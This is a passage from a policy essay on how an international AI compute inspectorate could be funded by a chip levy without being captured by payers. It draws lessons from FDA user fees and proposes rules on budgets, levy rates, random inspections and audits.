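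This doesn't prove that haste caused the harm. Drugs with ambiguous trial results probably take longer to review, so they are more likely to be approved near the deadline, and they may also be more likely to cause problems later.

Attributing later safety problems to the fees is harder still. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the fee law later received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% before it. But drugs and the FDA's approach to warnings may also have changed, and studies that counted only safety withdrawals found no increase.

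Regulators also rush without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.64 per cent of approvals, more than twice its share under an even spread. Drugs approved in these rushes had more serious side effects, including deaths. The researchers think officials were hurrying to meet internal targets, which could also happen at an agency funded entirely by taxes.

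The payers' influence is clearer in how the terms are set. Congress authorises the fees for five years at a time. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* gives September 2027 as the next expiry date, after which the agency would need new legislation to keep collecting them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry. The trade association BIO (2026) describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator" of the latest agreement. In minutes of one meeting, the FDA recorded that the companies accepted its cost estimates for outside assessments and asked for more detail on payroll in its financial reports.

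The companies also won concessions. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that negotiators had dropped a proposed $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people overseas. Instead, companies that ran those first human trials in the United States would get a $2 million fee reduction, though the terms were not yet final. In August the FDA released its proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

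The drug evidence applies best to the permissions an AI body would grant. Companies want new drugs approved quickly, but few data-centre owners would want inspectors to arrive sooner. An AI body would have to register new chips, approve transfers between sites and, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, authorise medium-sized training runs. A company with billions of dollars of chips awaiting registration would want a time limit on the decision. If the levy needed renewing every five years, the company could ask for a time limit in return for supporting the renewal.

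If the levy expired unless the United States and China both agreed to renew it, either government could also demand fewer inspections in return for keeping the body open. These disputes would be rarer than annual budget disputes, but the body would have far more to lose in each one. The treaty should therefore give the levy no expiry date.

### What states would lose

A secure income would also protect a badly run inspectorate. Suppose the director-general hired friends, spent too much on travel or sent inspectors to examine matters outside the treaty, such as the political content of a company's model outputs. Member states that funded the inspectorate through contributions could withhold them. Under a levy, they might have to dismiss the director-general or amend the treaty, both of which are difficult.

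The objection deserves weight because voters don't elect the head of an international organisation, and their governments' control of its budget is one of their few links to the inspectors. Curl notes that states dislike recurring expenses they don't directly control, and the State Department argued this more strongly in 1996 when it rejected UN taxes. The danger is real, since UNMOVIC received far more of Iraq's oil money than its work cost. Inspectors who enter private buildings and see commercial secrets need more supervision than most international officials.

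But withholding money is a poor way to supervise inspectors. It punishes the whole organisation for one fault, as when missing payments led the OPCW to suspend the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria. Only the largest payers can use it effectively, because a state on the IAEA's minimum rate owes only about €4,400 a year. In an AI agreement, the largest payers would be the states whose data centres most needed inspecting.

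States could keep most of their legitimate control over a levy-funded body by voting on how much it may spend and on what. They would lose their current ability to approve a budget and then not pay for it. The Federal Reserve is a partial model, since Congress writes its legal duties and the Senate confirms its governors, but neither votes on its budget. An AI body should be easier to control because its member states would also vote on its budget.

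### Rules that would limit capture

Member states would approve the budget by a majority that no single state could block. Curl points to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member has one vote regardless of how much it pays. The United States and China would probably resist this, since the draft by Scher and colleagues gives both a veto. If either kept its veto, the treaty would need a default budget for years without agreement, such as the previous budget adjusted for prices and the number of registered sites. Under that rule, a $450 million budget would rise to about $500 million if prices rose by 3.8 per cent and the body had to staff ten more sites.

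States could still weaken the body's independence by voting for too little money. A group of governments with large chip industries might freeze the budget, as IAEA members have done. The default also affects bargaining, because a state that wanted to spend more than other members might block an agreement to get the automatic increase. The formula therefore shouldn't be much more generous than most members would accept.

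Under a treaty formula, the secretariat would set the levy rate by dividing the approved budget by the computing capacity it expected companies to ship, and would publish the calculation. Nobody would negotiate the rate, so companies could not offer the body anything in return for a lower one. Because the rate would be set to raise only the approved budget, the body would also have no reason to favour higher chip production. Unlike the European Coal and Steel Community, it could not set its own rate, so it could not raise more money in an emergency without a vote.

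The forecast would also sometimes be wrong. If companies shipped 10 per cent fewer chips than expected, a $450 million budget would be $45 million short. A reserve could cover the gap until the secretariat corrected the next year's rate. A government might press for an optimistic forecast, which would lower the rate and leave the body short of money, so the treaty should specify which data the secretariat must use.

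A spending ceiling should apply to the whole budget, with any surplus returned. A cap on the cost of each inspection, like the fee caps on American reactor reviews, would give inspectors a reason to stop early. A ceiling on the levy rate could leave the body short of money. If a treaty halved production to 2.5 million chips a year at $31,250 each, a 0.5 per cent levy would raise only about $390 million, less than the cost of permanent inspectors at 100 sites. The treaty could let the rate rise above its normal limit when a production cap caused the shortfall.

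Any surplus beyond an agreed reserve would reduce the next year's levy. If the body spent $400 million of its $450 million, the charge per chip would fall from $89 to about $79. Unlike UNMOVIC's refund to Iraq, this would not give inspected governments a financial reason to end inspections. The ceiling would somewhat limit the body's freedom to respond to a crisis, such as the discovery of a secret cluster. Returning the surplus would make it harder to save for one, and might lead managers to spend whatever was left in December.

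Companies that pay the levy would have no vote on the budget, the levy rate or the deadlines for decisions. They could send written comments, and the body would publish its replies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answers comments on its fee rules. This would prevent the kind of negotiation that American drug companies have with the FDA. Governments could still speak for their companies, and no rule could prevent that without excluding the states themselves.

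Excluding companies would make the body more dependent on governments for technical knowledge. The American government, for example, would know more about Nvidia's unreleased chips than the inspectors and could choose what to tell them. The body could hire its own engineers, but many would come from chip companies and might hope to return. Banning them from working for a levy payer for two years after they leave would reduce that risk, but the body would probably have to pay them more.

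Payers would have no say in which sites are inspected. A published random procedure would choose most of the sites, and the inspectors would choose the rest. If 300 of the registry's 400 yearly visits were random, each of 800 sites would have a 37.5 per cent chance of a random visit each year. If a government persuaded inspectors not to choose a particular site, that site would still have only a 24 per cent chance of avoiding random visits for three years. The body could also assign inspectors at random, within limits on nationality and expertise.

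Random selection would also leave inspectors less able to follow up their own suspicions. National intelligence services could still influence the 100 visits left to the inspectors' judgement, because they would supply much of the evidence about hidden sites. An American tip about a Chinese data centre might be accurate and still serve American interests. The body should record where each tip came from and show its auditors how it decided which ones to pursue.

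Published audits would let member states see whether the body was wasting money or missing violations without cutting its budget to get answers. An outside auditor would check the accounts, and a separate team would repeat a sample of inspections, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The auditor would need a long, fixed term and could not come from a state with many registered chips, or a large government could also use the audit to apply pressure.

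If inspectors published their mistakes, a government that disliked a finding could use them to discredit the inspectors, and details of a failed inspection could help others hide chips. At the end of the first year, Duflo and colleagues gave Gujarat's regulator only summaries of the auditors' accuracy, which did not identify plants for punishment. An AI body could similarly publish its overall error rate every year and keep the details of each site confidential until any investigation had ended.
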